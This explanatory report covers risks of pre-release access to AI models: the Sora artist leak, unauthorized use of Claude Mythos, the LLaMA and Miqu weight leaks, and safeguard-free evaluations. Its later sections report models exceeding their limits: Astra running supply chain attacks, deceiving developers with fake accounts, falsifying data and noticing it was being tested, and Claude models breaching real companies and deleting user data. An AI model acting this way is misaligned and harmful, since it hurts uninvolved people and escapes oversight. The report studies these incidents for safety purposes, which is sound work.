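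OpenAI suffered some embarrassment but no obvious lasting harm. Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, told Goldman that the episode was "deeply ironic", since OpenAI had begun as a company that made its research open to all. OpenAI kept using artists as publicity. After the protest, it held private screenings of artists' films for industry executives, and in March 2025 it hosted a talk about members of the programme, *Sora Alpha Artists* (OpenAI, 2025). A year later it announced that it would scrap the Sora app (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*).

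According to Elwes, the artists who took part gave up their access and any place in future OpenAI programmes. OpenAI does not appear to have sued any of them. Artnet asked whether they feared repercussions and whether OpenAI could legally stop them from sharing their videos, but the group declined to answer.

### Was it whistleblowing?

A whistleblower reveals wrongdoing or danger that an organisation has kept hidden, usually to someone who can do something about it. The artists did reveal details of OpenAI's programme, including the approval of clips and the terms of the competition. Testers rarely criticise a developer in public, and outsiders would not otherwise have heard about these details. TechCrunch also understood the group to be accusing OpenAI of misleading people about Sora's abilities by controlling what testers could show. If that were true, customers would have had an interest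 in knowing.

But the leak was a protest, closer to civil disobedience than to whistleblowing. The letter called the testing arrangement unfair, but it did not identify a false claim about Sora or a fault that endangered anyone, and it did not say that OpenAI had broken the law by not paying its testers. Readers could judge whether the arrangement was unfair from the letter alone, and three hours of free access to Sora gave them no further evidence about pay. The access did draw attention to the letter, which would hardly have made international news by itself. That the leak was a protest doesn't make the complaint wrong, but it does affect what legal protection the artists could expect.

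California's main law on the safety of advanced AI, SB 53, would not have protected the testers even if it had been in force at the time. The law took effect in January 2026, and its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, not outside testers. Those employees are protected only if they report a breach of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. They must also report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so the law does not protect someone who goes to the press. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks,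 but the governor vetoed it two months before the Sora leak.

European law offers broader protection. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, expressly including the self-employed, volunteers and contractors' staff. A safety tester in Europe could well qualify. It is unclear whether an artist who tried out a video tool for free would, because that may not count as work. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects people who go public only in some circumstances, such as when an official report has brought no proper response or when the public is in imminent danger.

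The artists would have struggled to meet these conditions even if the AI Act had been covered in 2024. They alleged no breach of EU law and are not known to have reported one to any authority. The complaint about training data might be stronger today, because the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright. A tester would still need reasonable grounds to think the developer had broken that duty, and early access to a video generator shows very little about its training data.

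The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives outside testers in the United States one protection that does not depend on employment. It lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. This helps an evaluator who finds that a developer has lied to a regulator, but not one who finds a dangerous model that is legal, or one who tells a journalist.

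All of these laws protect people who pass on information, and none was written to protect someone who lets strangers use a company's system. It is hard to think of a danger that would require giving strangers access. A tester who found that Sora produced abusive images could send examples and the prompts to an authority, while opening the tool to everyone would only let more people make such images.

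### Would better terms have prevented it?

If OpenAI had paid the artists and let them criticise the programme, it would have removed most of the complaints in the letter, including the one about unpaid labour. Artists who could say publicly that the prizes were too low or the approval rule was oppressive would have had a way to be heard without leaking access, and they would have had a fee to lose if they leaked it. Tom's Guide argued instead that testers should keep their criticism until the product is out, when they can tell the whole story and others can check it. That is reasonable for faults in the product, which the developer may still be fixing. It is much less reasonable for complaints about the testers' own treatment, because by the launch their work is done and the developer no longer needs them.

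Better terms probably would not have been enough. Some 300 people worked under broadly the same conditions, and only about 20 are known to have protested, so the protesters' political views must have mattered as well as the terms. Elwes objected to how AI companies use artists' work in general. A fee for testing would not have addressed that objection, and might even have looked like a payment for silence. The employees who talked to Axios in 2026 did so even though they were presumably well paid.

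Paying testers has drawbacks for the developer besides the expense. A paid tester may hesitate to give negative feedback, and readers may discount a paid artist's praise, which was part of what OpenAI wanted from the programme. Letting testers criticise the programme has fewer drawbacks, provided the contract separates the programme from the product. OpenAI could have kept the turbo version and the launch date confidential while allowing artists to discuss pay, approvals and the competition. But OpenAI would not say publicly which details were confidential, so a cautious artist might have assumed that even complaining about money was forbidden.

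Freedom to criticise would probably have done more than payment to prevent this leak. The protesters gave up free use of a costly tool, which suggests that paying them a modest fee would not have stopped them. With that freedom, they could have published the letter without opening access to Sora, although the letter would have drawn much less attention. But no contract could have satisfied all 300 artists, and one tester with a working token was enough to open the page.

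## How outsiders got in through a partner: the Claude Mythos case

The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 tried to avoid notice, unlike the artists who opened Sora to the public and announced it at once. They reportedly had access for two weeks before the public heard about it. Losing control of Mythos was also much more dangerous, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had withheld it from the public.

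### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. As the leaked drafts had indicated, it gave Mythos Preview first to organisations whose software many people depend on, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Most are large technology or security companies, such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, but the list also includes the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the total as roughly 50 initial partners, though news reports often gave it as 40. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

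Anthropic wrote that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and the model had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

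Anthropic made these claims about its own product, and critics accused it of exaggerating. Mozilla provided some outside support, saying it had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Older models can find many of the same bugs but work more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

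Partners could use Mythos to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to release this version generally, and was still working on the safeguards it wanted before releasing such models more widely. Until then, its main protection against misuse appears to have been limiting who could use the model.

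On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in 15 countries, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications, which brought the total to about 200. In October it began moving Glasswing members into a larger programme, which has three levels of access and which security professionals can apply to join.

### What the group reportedly did

Almost everything known about the unauthorised use comes from one unnamed person. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, cited this person as well as documents its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group also supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

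Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes the person's account at length. The users belonged to a private Discord channel where people hunt for information about unreleased models. They ran bots that searched GitHub and other sites for details that developers had left unsecured. Contract work for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models had given one member permission to use some of those models and the related software. Bloomberg did not name the company. The group correctly guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for its other models.

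A model that runs on a developer's computers has an address where other software sends requests. Developers tend to name these addresses consistently, so someone who knows the pattern and the name of a new model may be able to work out its address. Mythos's name had been public since the document leak in March, and Anthropic officially announced it on 7 April, the same day the group says it got in.

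Knowing the address should not have been enough to get access to the model. A secure service checks who the user is, and then whether that user may use the model requested. The contractor's worker would have passed the first check with a valid login. If the account is accurate, the second check was missing or too loose, because permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models also gave access to one that the worker had not been invited to use. The person also told Bloomberg that the group had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models. Nobody has confirmed this, but if true, it would be more worrying than the use of Mythos itself, since it would mean that the weakness was not a mistake made in the rush of one launch.

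The person said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The group used Mythos regularly but reportedly sent no prompts about cybersecurity. It tried tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection by Anthropic.

How far to trust this account depends on its source. The passages Slashdot quotes suggest that Bloomberg's source was the contractor's worker whose permission the group used. That worker would know how the group got in, but would also have good reason to make the incident sound harmless. The live demonstration for reporters is strong evidence that the group could use the model at that time, but it doesn't show what the group had asked for in the previous two weeks. Anthropic may be able to check this if it kept records of the requests, but it has not published an answer.

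### The breach at Mercor

The source said that a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI models and works with several leading developers, had revealed Anthropic's naming format. Tom's Hardware reported that a group called TeamPCP had compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, and that another group, Lapsus$, exploited this to get into Mercor. The attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about job candidates. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

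The Mercor breach probably mattered less than Tom's Hardware suggested when it concluded that "Anthropic was breached because of a breach at Mercor." The stolen data may have saved the group some guesswork about where to look, but according to the source, the group still needed the contractor's permission to get in. Someone who evaluated Anthropic's models for a living might have known the naming format anyway, and Anthropic publishes the names that customers' software uses for its released models.

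Even so, the case shows how a disclosure leak can contribute to an access leak. A naming format is of little use to most people, but it became useful to someone who already had a login and was looking for a model it might open.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through one of its vendor environments. It had no evidence, it said, that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement confirms the investigation and where Anthropic was looking, but not the group's account of how it got in, who its members were or what they did with the model.

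The statement also suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the problem from Bloomberg. The group could still use Mythos when Bloomberg reported the story, and Anthropic would presumably have ended the access if its own monitoring had caught the group earlier. The group therefore had access from 7 April until at least about 21 April. Anthropic has not said publicly when the access ended.

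The finding of no wider effect came within about a day of the news, when the investigation can't have got far. No later findings by Anthropic, the contractor or any authority appear to be public. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes continuing investigations and closer oversight by authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia. But an AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as an official view. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its filing for an initial public offering that outsiders or insiders could gain unauthorised access to information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most technology companies could give a similar warning.

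### More users than partners

The contractor evaluated models for Anthropic and does not appear to have been a member of Project Glasswing. Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help with model development. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, said the group got in through the computer system reserved for those vendors. Even perfect selection of the fifty Glasswing partners might therefore not have prevented this leak.

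The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* located the weakness in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. Anthropic decides which of its employees can use a model and can watch what they do. An outside firm usually decides which of its own staff get logins, and it has to remember to remove people who change jobs. Anthropic may see requests from an approved vendor without knowing much about who typed them.

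The Glasswing partners create the same difficulty on a larger scale. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was "bound to happen". He was estimating from the outside, but even limited access at each partner would add up to thousands. If each of 50 organisations let 20 people use the model, there would be 1,000 users, and the June expansion to 200 organisations would raise that to 4,000. Large companies also hire their own contractors, often for the kind of security testing that Mythos was meant to help with.

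The number of computer systems also grows. Glasswing members could reach Mythos through Anthropic's API or through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each service has its own accounts and permissions, and a mistake in any of them could let in the wrong person. Anthropic has to rely on the cloud companies to avoid such mistakes and on every partner to keep its own logins safe.

The public cannot count the users with access to Mythos, or even the organisations. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* criticised Anthropic for naming the launch partners but not the other 40 or so organisations. In June Anthropic again declined to name the new participants, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A published list would show attackers which companies to target, which is a decent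 reason to withhold it, but without it nobody outside can judge whether too many organisations have access.

### Did the restricted release fail?

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that controlled release had "failed at its weakest link" before the model's abilities mattered. He said the breach took only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess on the first day. An expert quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". Tech Brew argued that a gradual rollout is of little use if outsiders can get in, and that other groups might have learned dangerous things from the model without telling anyone.

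Lindner went further and said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and one group's success through one contractor doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service found the same opening. His underlying worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic apparently failed to notice a group of hobbyists for two weeks. The case became public because someone involved talked to a reporter, which a spy would not have done.

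Tim Mackey of Black Duck, another security company, said Anthropic had in effect invited people to try to reach Mythos when it marketed the model as too powerful for the public. That fits a group whose hobby was tracking down unreleased models. But it is difficult to see what Anthropic could have done differently. It had to tell the public something about why it was withholding the model, and an honest explanation of the danger was bound to attract some people.

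The main reply to the critics is that nobody has found any harm. No attack has been traced to the group, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone reached its own systems. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and they kept it even though a few outsiders used the model to build websites. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A general release in April would have given every attacker the model at the same time as the defenders, so a restricted release with one known leak was still much safer.

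But the outcome was harmless largely because of who the intruders were. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers, including some with no formal security training, had asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. The hobbyists would not have needed much skill to do the same. Intent is "not a reliable safeguard", as the article put it, when a model can produce usable attacks by itself.

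Anthropic's monitoring may deserve a little of the credit. If the group avoided cybersecurity prompts because it feared detection, monitoring discouraged the most dangerous use without catching anyone. It would have done less to stop an attacker who needed only one good exploit and didn't mind losing access afterwards. Monitoring for dangerous requests is also a poor way to find an unauthorised user who makes harmless ones.

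The restricted release did much of what Anthropic wanted, but the critics are right that its access controls were weak. The leak also hurt Anthropic in a dispute that had little to do with Glasswing. The company was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, and its case rested partly on the claim that it rigorously controls access to its best models. The Next Web thought the incident would make that claim harder to defend.

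### When the weights themselves escape

The group never had Mythos on its own computers, as far as anyone has reported. In two older leaks, by contrast, the developers had sent the weights to outsiders, who could then copy them.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers, approving applicants case by case and prohibiting commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The files spread through BitTorrent, which copies data directly between users' computers, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but anyone who had already downloaded the files could keep using and sharing them. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on an ordinary laptop. It is still unclear who leaked the files, though an approved researcher is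 the obvious possibility.

That June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of misuse. Meta does not seem to have regarded the leak as a disaster, since in July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, including most businesses. LLaMA was also far weaker than the models of 2026, so we can learn little from its leak about what would happen if the weights of a model like Mythos got out.

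In the second case, the leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it behaved a lot like the models of Mistral, a French developer. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked version was quantised, meaning someone had rounded the weights to make the file smaller, which reduced its quality somewhat. Mensch also said that it carried a watermark. A watermark may help a developer identify a leaked copy, but it doesn't stop the copy from working. Mensch did not demand that the user remove the files, and jokingly suggested that the user credit Mistral instead.

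The person responsible in the Mistral case, like the contractor's worker in the Mythos case, worked for an outside organisation with legitimate access. But that organisation had received the model's weights, so Mistral could not stop the use of miqu by cancelling credentials, as Anthropic could with Mythos. A person who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

This difference helps explain why developers accept more risk with access than with weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining a recent model for more than a month, partly to protect weights from theft. Yet six weeks after news of the unauthorised use of Mythos, the company gave 150 more organisations access to the model as a service, without giving them a copy.

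Cancelling a credential helps only after the developer learns that the wrong person is using it, which took about two weeks in the Mythos case and perhaps longer in others that never came to light. Cancellation also can't take back anything the model has already written. If the group had spent those two weeks collecting working exploits, it would have kept them, and they would have remained dangerous until someone else found the same flaws and users installed the fixes.

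## Testing a model before its safeguards are finished

The harm an unauthorized user can do also depends on when they get access. Developers usually build a model's abilities first and finish its safeguards later, so a version from a few months before launch may be almost as capable as the finished product but refuse far fewer requests.

To guard against cyber abuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers alongside them, and searches past use for abusers it needs to stop. An early version can lack any of these safeguards. A checkpoint from partway through refusal training may refuse a dangerous request but answer a reworded version. Staff may not yet have connected the classifiers to every service that offers the model. Monitoring covers testers only if the developer has extended it to the endpoint they use.

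OpenAI's own use of Astra had gaps of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company tightened its internal rules before the launch and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. It paused any work that did not comply, so some work had been running without at least one of the new protections. AISI found another gap when it tested the model. It had meant to monitor its cyber tests using summaries of the model's reasoning, but in long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of these summaries failed to arrive.

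Testers sometimes want the safeguards off. In July 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 in runs that ended up reaching real systems. Neither model was for sale in the configuration AISI used, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. OpenAI said AISI had disabled Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability.

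A test of Astra's knowledge of biological threats shows why evaluators ask for helpful-only versions. Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly. To estimate the most the model might know, OpenAI then counted every refusal and partial answer as correct, which raised the score to 90%. Refusals and partial answers may therefore have hidden up to 16 correct answers. SecureBio also had a helpful-only version, which produced the first response that SecureBio had ever given full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, although its experts doubted that the plan would work well in practice.

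Early access is riskiest when a model's abilities are nearly complete but its safeguards are unfinished, which is also when evaluators learn the most from testing. An earlier version may be less dangerous because developers are still improving the model's abilities during training.

### Sora's year of testing

In early 2024, testers used a version of OpenAI's Sora without any of the protections planned for the product. In its later account of the red teaming, OpenAI does not name these testers or report what the model produced for them.

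That version had one protection, which was that OpenAI had removed the most explicit and violent material from the training data. OpenAI does this before all training, and it affects every later version of a model. The other protections were part of the product, so anyone who had got hold of the early version would have faced none of them. These protections included checks on prompts and uploads, a GPT model adapted to look for deceptive content, lists of blocked words, classifiers for the finished video, and a classifier that estimated whether a person in an image was under 18.

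The outside red teamers who began in September tried suggestive prompts and metaphors, and over many attempts they learned which words set off the filters and how to phrase requests to avoid triggering them. They then used the most worrying video they had obtained as the starting point for something worse.

For those three months, the red teamers knew how to get around filters that other people were relying on. Hundreds of artists had access at the same time, and if their version had the same faults, any of them could have found the same methods. The group that opened Sora to the public in November did so before this testing had finished.

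In the finished system, the checks on prompts alone stopped 97.25% of the prohibited samples of nudity and suggestive content, and the checks on the finished video caught only about one more sample in 200. A version without working prompt checks might therefore have been much less safe, unless the video checks would have caught the same samples.

### Early and final versions side by side

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 is a rare case of a developer publishing an early version's answers next to the final version's. The early version, "GPT-4-early", had learned to follow instructions but had few safety measures. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, it listed methods, while the final version, "GPT-4-launch", refused. OpenAI chose the examples in the card to show its progress, so they don't show how often the early version would have answered such requests.

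Recent system cards mostly compare a new model with the one before it. For example, Fortune reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber evaluation, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures help a customer choose between the two models, but they don't show how much an evaluator's copy of Astra would have answered in August.

The closest comparison in Astra's system card is between the ordinary model and a helpful-only one on three biology tests. The two scored about the same. The ordinary model did slightly better at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.40 against 0.35), and the helpful-only model did slightly better at predicting which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses could enter (0.45 against 0.42). This fits the idea that removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests without adding to its knowledge. But OpenAI used fairly harmless stand-ins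 for dangerous work, and they may have contained little that the ordinary model would refuse.

A later checkpoint of Astra could be harder to monitor than an earlier one, even with more safeguards around it. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and this works less well if the model can control what it writes there. Astra's control over this reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

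### What AISI found in Astra

On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a result from testing an unguarded, pre-release version of the model. AISI had given it difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet and every tool's responses.

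Astra was not asked to attack anyone outside the exercises, but in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews.

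AISI ran the test without Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity, so the 29.2% doesn't measure how often the released product attacks other people's software. Measuring how much the classifiers help would require running the same test with them switched on, and neither AISI nor OpenAI appears to have published that result. The 6.3% can't be used in its place because it comes from a different model.

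The comparison with Sol also does not separate willingness to attack from skill. AISI counted completed attacks, and Astra is much better at hacking, so Sol may have tried and failed more often. One of OpenAI's tests had the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and added an easier target that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a serious attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not train Astra for this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. That training may not have affected Astra's behaviour in AISI's exercises.

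OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for AISI's test, 60 of 499 samples (about 12%), and it is unclear why the two figures differ. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The drop suggests that Astra had misunderstood the rules, but it often reasoned about what was allowed and then went ahead anyway. It asked for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it proceeded after receiving only automated replies.

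AISI's main reservation is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, sometimes because it had noticed a real mistake in the setup. The result is much less alarming if the model attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they don't exist. AISI was still investigating this. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting on real ones.

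The result is good evidence that Astra has a tendency its classifiers need to contain. It matters less to ordinary customers than to people who use the model with fewer safeguards, such as evaluators and the few "alpha testers" of its advanced cyber abilities. An honest tester using such a version could cause harm just by giving it a hard problem and leaving its internet access on.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December, it reported that a pre-release model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

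AISI had again tested the model without its cyber safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter protections and required additional security checks for wider access. The test network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons: nobody was watching for intruders, some Windows protections were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. Still, a person with a stolen credential for the version AISI tested would have had these abilities without the released product's restrictions.

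### Test early or test late?

Testing a model early leaves the developer time to fix problems but gives outsiders a version with weaker safeguards. Testing later is safer, because the safeguards are in place and a leak would reveal little more than the launch will, but by then the developer may be unwilling to change much.

Sora had about three months of outside red teaming before its launch, which was enough for OpenAI to build new filters and have testers attack them again. By contrast, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had a near-final version of Astra for only three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model, because the time was so short and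 because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. It did so in about half the samples at the highest setting.

AISI also ran out of time with Astra. It measured the model's ability to control its written reasoning, but could not finish testing how well monitoring works when the model carries out long tasks with tools. Customers got the model before anyone outside OpenAI had a clear picture of how well that monitoring works.

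Late testing can still be useful when the fix is quick. A developer can tighten a classifier or withhold a feature within days, and OpenAI made its repairs to ChatGPT Agent in one day. A fault in the model itself may need more training, which means delaying the launch. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. A company has a reason to invite outside testers late if it wants to mention them in its announcement but doesn't want to hear bad news it would have to act on.

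Early test results can go out of date because the model keeps changing after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that auditors automatically withdraw findings once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. OpenAI keeps the jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, that testers found in earlier rounds and tries them again on later versions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). This checks whether old fixes still work, but it can't find faults that a later version has introduced.

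Developers can reduce the dilemma by giving different testers different versions of the model. Measuring the worst a model can do requires a version without safeguards, which a few evaluators with secure computers can test early. Larger, less closely supervised groups can test the safeguards later, at less risk because the safeguards are on. For Sora 2, OpenAI worked with internal red teamers and then invited a limited number of first users, who could not upload videos and faced restrictions on images of realistic people. OpenAI could learn from real use and loosen the rules afterwards, but people using a tightly restricted product will find few of the faults that appear when the restrictions are lifted.

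### Bing's test in India

All this assumes that somebody decides whether a version is ready for outsiders. Microsoft appears to have skipped that decision for an early version of GPT-4 in late 2022.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. Kokotajlo said he had been told the board had not approved the test.

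Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said it had approved them later.

Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, which would be weak evidence by itself, but Microsoft, against its own interest, confirmed the main points in its second answer. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's independent directors had learned of the missing approval from an employee, after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

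Little is known about what users in India experienced. A complaint on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 described a rude Bing chatbot called Sydney, but it is not certain that this was the same test or model. No serious harm is known. But OpenAI's red teamers were still looking for faults in GPT-4 that autumn, and they knew they were testing an unfinished model, while people searching with Bing presumably expected an ordinary search engine.

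### When the law counts a test as a release

Laws on advanced AI now require developers to publish safety information when they release a model, but giving a model to testers generally does not count as releasing it.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify or copy, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI could therefore give AISI a version without safeguards before publishing a report.

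As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 already excluded evaluation from its definition of deployment.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, including a public summary of the training data, once they place a model on the market. That means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Research, testing and development before that point are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. Giving a model to a government institute in London or Washington would hardly count as supplying the EU market anyway.

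These exemptions are sensible, since a duty to publish before every test would discourage developers from inviting testers. They are difficult to apply when outsiders test a model and use it for their own work at the same time. Many Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. California's publication duty had not yet begun if they were mainly evaluating the model, but it probably had if they were mainly using it to find flaws in their own software, assuming that Mythos was large enough for the law to cover. A partner could well have been doing both, and no court has yet had to decide which purpose was primary.

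A company could make a similar argument about a test like Bing's, because the test would collect data on how the model performed. The European exemption would be harder to use for a test on people doing ordinary searches.

Regulators may hear about a model before the public does. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. This can happen long before launch. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Neither law's reporting rule requires developers to tell the public which outsiders are testing a model or which of its safeguards are off.

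## Damage done by the tests themselves

A tester can follow every rule and still cause harm if the model under test attacks a computer outside the test. AISI simulated the internet in its exercises with Astra. In several other tests in 2026, models had access to the real internet and broke into the systems of uninvolved companies.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. An evaluator hides a piece of information, the flag, on a made-up company's network and tells the model to break in and find it. The model works by itself, sometimes for more than a day. Evaluators usually turn off the classifiers because they would block the exercise from the start. The safety of people outside the test therefore depends largely on whether the model can reach the internet.

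### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

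The exercises were among the checks Anthropic runs before it releases a model, and one of the three models was an internal research model. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, but they still had their safety training. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.7 probably did the most damage. The made-up company in its exercise had nearly the same name as a real company, which the model attacked in four runs. In July Anthropic reported that the model had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. The September report added that in the most aggressive run, the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

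Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, which removed it within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of the systems exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The research model got into one company's systems and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information. It had tried eight times to give up the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it going.

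Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. It started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found the first three incidents, the earliest from April. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. The search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them from training and other kinds of test, and found nothing else as serious.

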